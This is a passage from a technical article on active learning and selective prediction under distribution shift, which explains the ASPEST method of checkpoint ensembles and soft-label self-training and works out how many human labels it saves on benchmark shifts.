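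One possible explanation is that a barely trained network's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. To test this, Hacohen and colleagues calculated margins with a second network trained on all the labels in CIFAR-10. Selecting the most uncertain examples by this measure gave even worse results than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hard examples therefore seem to be a poor choice at first, even when they can be identified reliably.

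Nobody can say in advance how many labels count as few. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, a procedure that compares random selection with two strategies, one that picks typical examples and one that picks atypical examples, to decide whether a given number counts as few.

TypiClust's networks had no earlier training on labelled source data. A model that has already learned the classes elsewhere may need less help with easy cases. As a rough check, the table gives Chen and colleagues' AUACC results for ensembles of five networks, with random and margin sampling at the smallest and largest budgets they tried.

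| Source → target | Labels | Random | Margin | Labels | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 100 | 0.794 | 0.786 | 1,000 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | 500 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 2,000 | 0.907 | 0.920 |
| FMoW | 500 | 0.694 | 0.702 | 2,000 | 0.770 | 0.789 |
| Amazon Review | 500 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 2,000 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| DomainNet, photographs → clip art | 500 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 2,000 | 0.716 | 0.758 |

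On all five shifts, margin sampling improved relative to random sampling as the number of labels grew. On the house numbers, random sampling was slightly ahead at 100 labels, though by less than the variation between runs. The number of labels per class can't fully explain this trend, because margin sampling was already ahead on DomainNet with 500 labels, which is fewer than two for each of its 345 classes.

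### Cases that attract queries but teach little

Some cases remain uncertain however many labels the model gets. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None consistently beat random selection, even when the model started with half of the data labelled.

The problem was groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, which made up 25–30% of the pool. Some required reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others required outside knowledge or were too vague to have one answer. The acquisition functions gave these questions high scores because the models were always unsure about them and they differed from the other questions. The methods therefore requested labels for many of them early on and turned to easier questions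 only as the hard ones ran out. Random selection picked each kind of question in proportion to its share of the pool.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. But they found the outliers by training a model on labels for the whole pool, which nobody has at the start of a real project. They suggest that a system could instead learn to abstain on such cases, as Zhu and Nowak's algorithm does when two labels are almost equally likely. Which questions are outliers depends on the model, and newer models can read text in images.

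BALD has a related weakness, because it selects the examples whose labels would reveal the most about the model's parameters, even if those parameters don't matter for the cases the model will receive. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) illustrates this with a model that fits a curve to data with one input variable. BALD's score keeps rising with distance from the labelled points, so it always favours a more distant example. Enlarging the pool can therefore make BALD perform worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme examples.

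They revived an alternative from 1992 under the name EPIG (expected predictive information gain). It scores an input x by how much its label y would reveal, on average, about the labels y* of cases x* drawn from the target data:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*)

Here I is mutual information, which is 0 if knowing one label would not change the model's prediction of the other. A strange image unrelated to the target cases therefore scores close to 0, however uncertain the model is about it. Kirsch and colleagues tested a variant of EPIG that considers many target cases jointly. It did better than BALD on a pool of handwritten digits, both with and without irrelevant pictures of clothing mixed in. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, by Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, later developed the idea.

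In active selective prediction, the pool is the target data, so irrelevant images are less of a concern, but rare and damaged ones still are. A simple compromise is to label examples with neither very high nor very low uncertainty. In *NeuroADDA* (2025), which adapts models to new microscope images of brain tissue, selecting examples of median uncertainty worked best in most cases.

### How much better than random?

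Active domain adaptation uses the same labelling loop as active selective prediction, but the model then answers every case. Its methods often select examples that are both uncertain and unlike the source data. AADA, for instance, combines entropy with the output of a second network that distinguishes source from target data, according to *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025).

Methods designed for distribution shift don't always beat random selection. CLUE was designed for active domain adaptation, but when Chen and colleagues used it with ensembles and 2,000 labels, it had a lower AUACC than random selection on FMoW, Amazon Review and DomainNet's clip art. With a single network it beat random selection on all three, so the problem may be how they adapted it to ensembles.

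*RoCA* (2025), a study of driving systems moved between Singapore and Boston, reports a more favourable result. Selecting target data by the model's uncertainty led to smaller path errors and fewer collisions than selecting it at random, whether people labelled 5%, 10% or 15% of the data. The training method also mattered. In one set of tests, RoCA's own training with a random 5% of the data gave an average path error of 0.644, compared with 0.711 for ordinary fine-tuning with a random 15%.

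Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern without distribution shift. On three image datasets, with every experiment repeated 20 times, active learning improved on random selection by only 1–4%. Altering the training images or starting from a pretrained network improved results by up to 60%, usually with much less computation. Active learning still helped a little when combined with these techniques, but only margin sampling, BADGE and Galaxy did so consistently, and those three performed similarly. The k-center approach sometimes did no better than random selection.

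Other recent gains are similarly modest. In one experiment from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% when the examples to label were chosen at random, 63.4% with margin sampling and 64.6% with BADGE.

Random selection does badly when the important cases are rare. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), models trained on randomly selected images of potatoes and steel were very poor at finding the defective areas. Label shift lowered every strategy's performance but did not change their ranking. When every image in the pool had a defect but only 5% of the images in deployment did, performance on steel was very poor with every strategy. Collecting a more representative pool would have helped more than improving the selection strategy.

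A simple adjustment to random selection can remove much of its disadvantage against active learning. *nnActive* (2025) compared the two for outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans. Every active-learning method beat plain random selection, but most did not reliably beat a version that drew a fixed share of its samples from regions containing the structures. Plain random selection also gave people the least to outline, so it is unclear how much of their time active learning saved.

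Many of these differences are small enough for chance to matter. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the published performance of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. It therefore recommends comparing each method with repeated random draws, because a single draw could hide or create an advantage of a few points.

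## How does the ASPEST method train a classifier to abstain better?

ASPEST averages a classifier's predictions over many stages of training, then trains the classifier to match those averages. The averages tend to be less confident than the finished classifier, so matching them limits the overconfidence that comes from training on a few new labels. People label the cases where the top two classes have the closest average scores.

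ASPEST stands for "active selective prediction using ensembles and self-training". Chen and colleagues proposed it in the same 2024 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* paper that named the problem. The operator has a fixed batch of n unlabelled target inputs and a classifier trained on source data. People label M of the inputs over T rounds. The classifier answers or abstains on the remaining n − M, and only these count towards its score. The paper assumes that people's labels are always right.

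Because the whole batch is available from the start, the classifier can train on the same inputs it will later classify. This suits a customer who uploads a year's worth of images and wants them all classified, but works less well for a clinic, where patients arrive one at a time.

### Averaging over networks and over time

The simplest way to get a more cautious confidence score is to average the predicted probabilities of several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, did this with networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Such networks tend to agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the confidence of the average. A selective predictor therefore abstains on more of the unfamiliar inputs.

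They tested this by training networks on MNIST digits and adding images of letters to the test set, for which every answer was wrong. A single network run repeatedly with random parts switched off made many mistakes even at high confidence. The ensembles were much more reliable. On ImageNet, averaging five networks cut the error from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten cut it to 18.7%. Five is a common choice because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out.

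Averaging checkpoints, which are snapshots of one network at different points in its training, takes less computation than training several networks. Hugh Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Checkpoint Ensembles*, averaged the predictions of the best checkpoints from a single run. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over the best single checkpoint, while five separately trained networks raised it by about 4. The single run took about 50 passes through the data, compared with 280 for the five networks. Averaging the checkpoints' weights instead of their predictions made accuracy worse.

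*Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* uses checkpoints in another way, abstaining when the earlier ones disagree too much with the final model.

ASPEST averages over both networks and checkpoints. Its five networks all start with the source classifier's weights and differ only through randomness in later training, such as the order of the examples. They probably share more mistakes than separately trained networks would. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that different random starting weights encourage networks to reach different solutions. Chen and colleagues accept that separately trained networks might work better, but training a large model five times from scratch would take far more computation.

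### The algorithm

ASPEST keeps a table, P, with a row for each target input and a column for each class. Each entry is the average probability that the checkpoints so far have given that class. Suppose the table already averages C checkpoints, and a new one gives input i a probability s of belonging to class k. The update is

P(i, k) ← (C × P(i, k) + s) ÷ (C + 1), and then C ← C + 1

ASPEST can then discard the checkpoint, because it uses only the predictions. For the SVHN house numbers, the table of predictions has 26,032 rows and 10 columns and takes up about a megabyte.

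With the default settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make five copies of the source classifier and train each for 1,000 more steps on source data. Add its predictions to P every 200 steps.
2. Calculate each unlabelled input's margin from its row of P. Have people label the M/10 inputs with the smallest margins.
3. Reset P and C to zero.
4. Train each copy on all the target labels so far, together with source data. Add its predictions to P every five epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the target labels.
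5. Find the inputs whose highest entry in P is at least 0.9 but less than 1. Use their rows as pseudo-labels, which are labels supplied by the model itself.
6. Draw a random sample of these inputs, up to 10% of n. Train each copy on them for 20 epochs, again with source data, and add its predictions to P every five epochs.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after ten rounds.

The final answer for each input is the class with the highest entry in its row, and that entry is the confidence score g(x).

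In step 4, training minimises

(average of −ln s_y over the target labels) + λ × (average of −ln s_y over the source data)

where s_y is the probability that the copy gives to the correct label. In step 6, it minimises

(average of Σ q_k ln(q_k ÷ s_k) over the pseudo-labels) + λ × (average of −ln s_y over the source data)

where q_k is the pseudo-label's probability for class k and s_k is the copy's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

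The default for λ is 1, which gives source and target data equal weight. With 500 labels, leaving out the source data lowered AUACC from 0.716 to 0.686 on DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, which has 345 classes, but raised it slightly, from 0.966 to 0.970, on the house numbers, which have only ten.

Step 3 discards outdated predictions. With 100 labels on the house numbers, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 25% before the first round to 71% after the tenth, so keeping the early predictions would have made the average worse.

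Chen and colleagues tuned λ, the number of copies, the number of rounds and the 0.9 cut-off on a separate shift, from photographs to infographics. They then used the same values for every other dataset.

### Two inputs and three checkpoints

Suppose there are two classes, and three checkpoints give these probabilities for the first class:

| Input | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average in P | Margin |
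|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

For input A, the first class's entry in P is 0.90 after the first checkpoint, 0.75 after the second and 0.60 after the third. The second class's entry is then 0.40, so the margin is 0.20 and A is a candidate for labelling. The last checkpoint alone would have chosen the second class with a confidence of 0.70.

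Input B has an average of 0.95, which is above the 0.9 cut-off, so it can enter self-training with the pseudo-label (0.95, 0.05).

Unlike BALD, the margin doesn't show whether the checkpoints disagreed about an input or were all unsure of it.

### Learning from its own predictions

In self-training, the model labels some target inputs and then trains on those labels, as the review *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes. People don't have to make these pseudo-labels, so there can be many of them. With 100 human labels on the house numbers, people label 10 images in each round, while ASPEST can add up to 2,603 pseudo-labelled images.

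Many of these labels may be wrong. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more certain of them. The usual precaution is to keep only confident predictions. This works in practice, but *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes that its theoretical justification is heuristic. It is also weak under distribution shift, because the model may be confidently wrong.

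ASPEST also uses soft pseudo-labels. A hard pseudo-label gives the predicted class a probability of 1, while a soft one keeps the model's own probabilities. The difference matters because each training step changes a class's raw output in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. Suppose a copy currently gives input B's first class a probability of 0.97:

- With a hard target of 1, the difference is +0.03, so training raises the confidence. It keeps pushing until the confidence reaches 1.
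- With a soft target of 0.95, the difference is −0.02, so training lowers the confidence. It stops pushing at 0.95.

The more common cross-entropy loss would have the same effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence if the soft targets were the same, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the copy being trained.

Soft targets help only if they are less confident than the copies. Chen and colleagues trained a network on 100 target labels for 200 epochs, in separate tests on house numbers and Amazon reviews. The network's median confidence rose during training for wrong answers as well as right ones. Soft targets averaged over earlier checkpoints as well as the latest one are therefore usually less confident than the latest network.

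Suppose that input B belongs to the second class. Hard pseudo-labels would push the wrong answer's confidence towards 1, where no threshold could exclude that answer without excluding everything else. Soft pseudo-labels would hold its confidence near 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 would still accept the answer, but a threshold of 0.97 would reject it.

People are unlikely to find this mistake, because B's margin of 0.90 puts it near the end of the labelling queue. The model's answer will change only if training on labels for other images happens to correct it. Self-training may also spread the mistake to similar images.

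Soft pseudo-labels are also only as accurate as the probabilities they come from. If 30% of the answers with a confidence of 0.95 are wrong, 0.95 is much too high a target. *DA-Cal* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, warns that such poorly calibrated labels push training in the wrong direction and can worsen confirmation bias.

ASPEST leaves inputs with a confidence of exactly 1 out of self-training, because their soft labels are the same as hard ones. When Chen and colleagues included them, AUACC on the house-number images fell from 0.888 to 0.870 with 100 labels, but hardly changed with 500.

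ASPEST uses hard human labels, which assign each image a single class, even though the images it selects may be ambiguous to people too. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people re-label some MNIST digits and recorded their uncertainty. Training on these soft labels improved calibration on difficult images, so soft labels might also help ASPEST.

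### Which parts make the difference?

Chen and colleagues removed the checkpoint averaging and the self-training separately to see what each contributed. The table gives the AUACC for each version. Every version averages five copies and selects inputs by margin.

| Version | House numbers, 100 labels | House numbers, 500 labels | Clip art, 500 labels | Clip art, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
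| Neither | 0.786 | 0.943 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Checkpoints only | 0.781 | 0.943 | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| Self-training only | 0.838 | 0.965 | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| Both (ASPEST) | 0.888 | 0.966 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

On the clip art, checkpoints and self-training each help alone, and they help more together. On the house numbers, checkpoints alone make no clear difference, but with 100 labels, adding them to self-training raises AUACC by another 0.05. This suggests that they help there mainly by providing better pseudo-labels. With 500 labels, they add almost nothing to self-training.

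The result of 0.888 with five copies was probably somewhat lucky. ASPEST scored 0.849 with four copies, 0.845 with six, 0.867 with seven and 0.886 with eight. There is no obvious reason why five copies should be better than both four and six, and each figure averages only three runs. All of these scores are well above the 0.786 for five copies with neither part, so ASPEST clearly helps, but the extra benefit of combining the two parts is less certain.

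The cut-off for pseudo-labels also matters when labels are scarce. A cut-off of 0.1 includes every house-number image except those with a confidence of exactly 1, because the highest of ten probabilities is always at least 0.1. With 100 labels, AUACC was 0.838 at this cut-off, 0.05 lower than at the default cut-off of 0.9. On the clip art with 500 labels, the difference was only about 0.01.

The number of rounds matters even more. The next table shows results on the house numbers with 100 labels. "Ensemble" means five copies without checkpoints or self-training.

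| Rounds | Labels per round | Ensemble | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.699 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.753 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.784 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.768 | 0.913 |

If people labeled all 100 images at once, ASPEST would do worse than the simpler method. In a separate one-round test, self-training raised the AUACC of the checkpoint average by only 0.006 on both house numbers and Amazon reviews. The benefit of self-training seems to build up over the rounds, probably because improving the model also improves the selection of images to label next. On the clip art, ASPEST was already slightly ahead after one round, at 0.694 versus 0.684. The model's initial accuracy there was 37%, so its first pseudo-labels may have been better.

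A higher AUACC can mean that the model abstains better or just that it makes fewer mistakes. With 100 labels on the house numbers, a single network with margin sampling had an accuracy of 58.1% and an AUACC of 0.768, while ASPEST had 71.8% and 0.888. At those accuracies, a perfect ranking would give AUACCs of 0.896 and 0.956, and a random ranking would give about 0.581 and 0.718. On a scale from 0 for perfect to 1 for random, the single network scores about 0.4 and ASPEST a little under 0.3. So ASPEST did improve the ranking, but its higher accuracy accounts for roughly 70% of the increase in AUACC.

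The overconfidence ratio fell much more sharply, from 13.18% to 0.10%, but this comparison overstates ASPEST's benefit. The ratio counts mistakes made with a confidence of exactly 1, and an ensemble's average confidence can reach 1 only if practically every checkpoint's does. Any ensemble would therefore tend to have a lower ratio than a single network, and the paper doesn't report the ratio for an ensemble without ASPEST's additions.

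Chen and colleagues also tried adding DANN, a technique that trains a network to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a second network can't tell them apart. This raised AUACC on the house numbers from 0.966 to 0.970 with 500 labels, but lowered it from 0.888 to 0.846 with 100. They suggest that DANN sometimes fails to align the two datasets correctly.

### Computing cost

ASPEST takes about five times as much computation as adapting a single network, because it trains five copies. Checkpoints add little computation, since they only require predictions on the batch. Chen and colleagues estimate that ASPEST's computation grows at the same rate as an ordinary five-copy ensemble's, although self-training adds some steps.

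With 500 labels, a full run on Nvidia A100 processors took 18 minutes for the Otto product records, 24 minutes for the house numbers and 2 hours 48 minutes for the FMoW satellite images. Over ten rounds, people labeling the satellite images would wait about 17 minutes between batches of 50. These runs trained the copies one after another, so training them in parallel could make the wait much shorter.

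Chen and colleagues say that adapting a model this way takes much less computation than training it on the source data. Their settings support this for the Amazon reviews, where source training took about 384,000 steps and ASPEST needs at most about 49,000. For the digits, however, ASPEST with 500 labels needs at least 11,500 steps even before self-training, more than the roughly 9,400 used to train on MNIST. The total computation is still small because the network is small.

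Once training ends, P already contains the answers for the batch. An input from outside the batch has no row in P, so the operator would have to run it through the five final copies, or save the checkpoints as well.

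## How many human labels does the combination save?

ASPEST saves about 95% of the human labels on the shift from MNIST digits to house numbers when 90% of the model's answers must be right. On the seven other shifts that Chen and colleagues tested, it saves 9% to 51%, with accuracy targets of 70% to 90%. These figures count both the labels people supply for training and the cases they decide later.

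### Counting all the labels

Suppose people label M of the n target cases for training, and the updated model answers a share c of the rest. People then have to decide the remaining cases too, so the total number of human labels is

H = M + (1 − c)(n − M)

Coverage alone can make the saving look larger than it is. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 cases and defers 400. If people label 200 of those 400 in advance and don't update the model, coverage rises from 60% to 75%, because the model now answers 600 of the remaining 800 cases. But people still label 400 cases in total, so H stays at 400. An active learner that picks uncertain cases gets some of this artificial increase in coverage, since the model would have deferred many of them anyway.

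The formula counts a training label and a deferral as equal work. It leaves out the validation labels an operator needs to set the threshold.

### The house numbers

The SVHN test set has 26,032 images. Chen and colleagues report coverage for each training budget, and the other columns in this table are calculated from their figures. The first row is for an ensemble of five networks without any target labels.

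| Training labels | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Deferrals | Total human labels | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 26,001 | 26,001 | up to 3 |
| 100 | 52.10% | 12,421 | 12,521 | up to 1,351 |
| 500 | 89.22% | 2,752 | 3,252 | up to 2,278 |
| 1,000 | 98.70% | 325 | 1,325 | up to 2,471 |

The last column matters because the rows differ in quality as well as in human work. The target allows a tenth of the accepted answers to be wrong, so when people label fewer images, more mistakes can remain in the finished batch. With 100 training labels, up to 5% of all the images end up with the wrong digit, and with 1,000, up to 9.5% do.

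With 1,000 labels, nearly all of the saving comes from a more accurate classifier, and abstention hardly matters any more. If the model never abstained, it would be right on 89.20% of the remaining images, which is within a point of the target. It would make about 2,700 mistakes, and only about 230 of them are among the 325 images it defers.

The best budget also depends on batch size. If coverage stayed the same for smaller batches, 500 training labels would lead to less total work than 1,000 for any batch under about 5,700 images.

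### Which comparison is fair?

The paper's main comparison is between ASPEST with 1,000 labels and four active-learning methods that never abstain. The best of the four is 82.26% accurate, so the paper describes them all as failing to reach 90% and gives no coverage for them. This makes the gain look larger than it is, because anyone could add a threshold to those models so that they abstain too. A single network with margin sampling and a threshold answers 82.19% of the images at 90% accuracy. The four models also appear to be single networks, while ASPEST averages five.

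The next table compares methods that can all abstain. Each method except the first uses 1,000 training labels. The totals are again calculated from the paper's coverage figures.

| Method | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Total human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no target labels | 0.12% | 26,001 |
| Single network, random selection | 75.57% | 7,115 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 82.19% | 5,458 |
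| Ensemble, random selection | 83.67% | 5,088 |
| Ensemble, margin sampling | 92.75% | 2,815 |
| ASPEST | 98.70% | 1,325 |

About three-quarters of the total saving comes from labelling 1,000 random images and retraining one network. Using an ensemble and choosing the images by margin saves another 4,300 labels. ASPEST's own additions, checkpoint averaging and self-training, save about 1,490 more, which is a small part of the total saving but halves the remaining labelling work.

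### Where the savings are smaller

The table below gives the total human labels for the other seven shifts, calculated in the same way. The column for no training labels uses a single network or an ensemble, whichever needs fewer human labels. The last column compares that total with the total for ASPEST at 2,000 training labels.

| Target data (accuracy required) | Cases | No training labels | ASPEST, 500 | ASPEST, 1,000 | ASPEST, 2,000 | Saving |
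|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 (90%) | 30,000 | 12,771 | 12,188 | 11,631 | 11,293 | 12% |
| FMoW (70%) | 22,108 | 13,800 | 10,645 | 9,473 | 6,721 | 51% |
| Amazon Review (80%) | 22,500 | 14,443 | 14,043 | 13,694 | 13,117 | 9% |
| DomainNet clip art (80%) | 14,604 | 10,785 | 9,332 | 9,165 | 8,518 | 21% |
| DomainNet paintings (70%) | 21,850 | 16,947 | 15,511 | 15,074 | 14,811 | 13% |
| DomainNet sketches (70%) | 20,916 | 18,845 | 17,270 | 16,849 | 16,022 | 15% |
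| Otto (80%) | 12,376 | 3,999 | 3,131 | 2,797 | 2,596 | 35% |

On CINIC-10, going from 500 to 2,000 training labels takes 1,500 more labels but avoids about 2,400 deferrals, a net saving of only about 900 labels. On the paintings, going from 1,000 to 2,000 training labels saves just 263.

CINIC-10 also shows that coverage can be misleading. A single network with 2,000 labels chosen by margin has a coverage of 61.7%, up from 57.4% with no labels. But coverage would have risen to 61.5% without any training if people had labelled 2,000 images that the original network would have deferred. The total number of human labels falls only from 12,771 to 12,721. With 2,000 random labels, it rises to 13,656, so the labels take more work than they save.

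On the Amazon reviews, averaging five networks, which takes only computing time and no target labels, cuts the total from 16,472 to 14,443. ASPEST with 2,000 labels then saves another 1,326. A small number of labels can increase the total here. With 500 labels chosen by margin, a single network's total was 19,314, although its coverage varied by about 11 points between runs.

FMoW, the satellite image dataset, has the largest saving in this table but also one of the loosest accuracy targets. With 2,000 labels, ASPEST answers about 15,400 of the remaining images, and the target allows up to 4,600 of those answers to be wrong. Chen and colleagues set lower targets for harder datasets, so the savings on different datasets don't all correspond to the same accuracy.

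On the sketches, the classifier's accuracy still limits how many images it can answer. After 1,000 labels it is right on only 28% of the remaining images, so even with a perfect confidence score it could answer at most 40% of them at 70% accuracy. ASPEST answers 20% at that accuracy.

### Results over all thresholds

The totals depend on the accuracy target, so AUACC is a useful check because it summarises performance across all thresholds. Without domain adaptation, ASPEST had the highest AUACC of the 15 methods on all eight shifts at all three budgets, though its lead was often small.

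Domain adaptation also trains on the unlabelled target data. Chen and colleagues added two domain adaptation methods, DANN and CDAN, to both ordinary ensembles and ASPEST. CDAN is a variant of DANN that also takes the predicted class into account. The table gives AUACC with 500 labels. "Best ensemble" means the highest ensemble score among the ways of choosing which cases to label.

| Target data | Best ensemble | Best ensemble with domain adaptation | ASPEST | ASPEST with DANN |
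|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.970 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.912 |
| FMoW | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| Amazon Review | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| Clip art | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Paintings | 0.567 | 0.589 | 0.587 | 0.596 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Otto | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.884 |

Ordinary ensembles learn only from the labelled cases, while ASPEST's self-training also uses unlabelled target cases. When domain adaptation lets the ensembles use those cases too, they nearly match ASPEST on most shifts and narrowly beat it on FMoW and the paintings. Much of ASPEST's advantage may therefore come from using the unlabelled cases at all, and less from how it uses them. The comparison isn't exact, because the best ensemble was chosen after the results were known and the tests with domain adaptation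 used a different amount of initial training.

Adding domain adaptation to ASPEST can lower or raise the total number of human labels. On the house numbers with 1,000 labels, DANN lowers the total from 1,325 to 1,153. It raises the total from 12,521 to 16,204 on the house numbers with 100 labels, and from 6,721 to 7,435 on FMoW with 2,000 labels. An operator with only a few labels can't easily tell in advance which will happen.

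A small difference in AUACC can save many human labels. On FMoW with 2,000 labels, ASPEST scores 0.799 and an ensemble with margin sampling scores 0.789. At the 70% target, that difference corresponds to about 1,370 fewer human labels for ASPEST.

### How reliable are these figures?

Each result is an average of three runs. On the house numbers with 100 labels, ASPEST's coverage has a standard deviation of 4 points, or about 1,000 images. Most of its other results vary by less than a point, so its lead over the other methods is probably real on these datasets.

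The savings may not carry over to current models. The house-number classifier is a small network with four convolutional layers. The review classifier uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trains only the layers added on top of it. The FMoW and DomainNet experiments use images shrunk to 96 × 96 pixels to save computation. A stronger model might be more accurate on the target data from the start, which would leave fewer human labels to save. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiments independently or run them with newer models.

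A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues used the true labels of all the remaining images to find the thresholds that gave the highest coverage at 90% accuracy. An operator doesn't have those labels, so they would have to collect validation labels and probably choose a stricter threshold to be safe, both of which would add to the total number of human labels. For the house numbers with 1,000 training labels, even 500 validation labels would add more work than all of the deferrals.

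The experiments also assume perfect labels, although the paper warns that the model could learn from inaccurate or biased ones. Every test scores the model on the same batch it adapted to, so none measures how many labels people would save on later images, when the training labels might help again or might already be out of date.

### When asking for a label replaces the prediction

ASPEST collects its training labels before it defers cases, but in many workplaces the two happen at once. *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions*, by Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh, gives the example of a website that looks for videos that break its rules. If a reviewer watches a video, the site gets a training label and no longer needs the model's answer for that video, so asking for a label is the same as abstaining.

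They describe the system by a classifier h and a rule r, where r(x) = 1 means that the system sends case x to a person. The aim is to minimise

the average loss of h on cases with r(x) = 0

while r sends at most a share ρ of cases to people. The difficulty is that the system sees labels only for cases with r(x) = 1, but the loss counts only those with r(x) = 0. If reviewers always received the same kind of video, their labels would say nothing about the model's mistakes on all the others.

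Amin and colleagues proved that a system can't solve this problem while staying within its long-run limit. To learn about as fast as if it saw every label, it needs on the order of (ρ + η) × T requests over T cases, where η is the lowest loss that any allowed pair of h and r can achieve. With ρ = 10%, η = 5% and 20,000 cases, that is about 3,000 requests instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. The extra requests are for cases the model could otherwise have answered. Once training ends, the system can return to sending only 10% of cases to people.

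Their main algorithm makes these extra requests at random, with a higher probability for cases on which the remaining candidates for h and r would have very different losses. It then weights each chosen case by one divided by its probability of being chosen, which keeps the estimated loss close to the true loss despite the uneven sampling.

The larger tests used a simpler method. It gives half the weight to how close a case is to the decision boundary and half to a second model, which predicts where the classifier makes mistakes from similar cases that people have already labelled. The tests compared this method with margin sampling on ten datasets. In each test, linear classifiers processed 20,000 cases, and people labelled 20% of them.

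The combined method did better than margin sampling on eight of the ten datasets. On ijcnn, it made 310 mistakes on the cases it answered, compared with 420 for margin sampling, and on CIFAR it made 701 compared with 849. Margin sampling did better on the HIGGS physics data, where most mistakes had a confidence close to 50%. On the cod-rna data, where the combined method did better, many mistakes were confident ones, far from the decision boundary. Distribution shift can produce such mistakes, but these experiments involved no shift, and the theory assumes that all cases come from one distribution.

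*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies a closely related problem, in which the learner also sees a label only when it abstains. In this setting, there may be cases that no available classifier can get right, so abstaining on them may be the best policy even in the long run.

### What is an answer worth?

A total of human labels is a good measure only if mistakes are cheap or the accuracy target already reflects their cost. *Value-Aware Active Learning* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much a model is worth to the people who use it. A correct answer has a value of 1, a deferral 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the model defers a share ρ of cases and is right on a share α of the rest, its average value per case is

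V = (1 − ρ) × (α − k(1 − α))

A model with a value of 0 is no better than having people decide every case, and one with a negative value is worse. If confidence equals the true probability of being right, the best threshold is k/(k + 1), because an answer with exactly that probability has an expected value of 0. This is Chow's rule in another form. In the earlier example, a review costs $5 and a mistake $50. A correct answer saves the $5 review, while a wrong one costs a net $45, so k = 9 and the threshold is 0.9.

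At those prices, ASPEST's large saving in human labels on the house numbers would not reduce the total cost. Having people label all 26,032 images would cost about $130,000. With 1,000 training labels, ASPEST needs only 1,325 human labels, which cost about $6,600, but its roughly 2,470 mistakes cost another $123,500, so the total is again about $130,000. The threshold only ensures that 90% of the accepted answers are right on average. Many of them are much less likely than that to be right, and the losses on these cancel out the gains from the better ones. A stricter threshold would accept fewer answers and save money. If a mistake cost $10 instead, even the existing threshold would reduce the total cost by about three-quarters.

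*Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking models by accuracy amounts to setting k to 0, which treats mistakes as harmless. In customer support, for example, sending a request to a human agent is a nuisance, but misreading it and starting the wrong automatic process is worse. The paper also finds that simple, well-calibrated models can be worth more than complex ones that are hard to calibrate, and that standard measures become even less reliable when the data shift.

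The value of an answer also affects which cases people should label. When k = 8, the threshold is 0.89, so labeling a case with a confidence of 0.5 is of little use if the model still defers similar cases afterward. The 2023 paper therefore proposes threshold-oriented sampling, in which people label the cases whose confidence is closest to the threshold.

Sayin and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on four text datasets, starting from one labelled example per class. The table gives the model's value on DBPedia, where it sorts Wikipedia texts into nine categories. People labelled 30 texts per round, and the model's inputs were word and phrase frequencies.

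| Cost of a mistake, k | Threshold | Margin sampling | Random selection | Threshold-oriented sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.942 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.431 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.182 | 0.330 | 0.392 |

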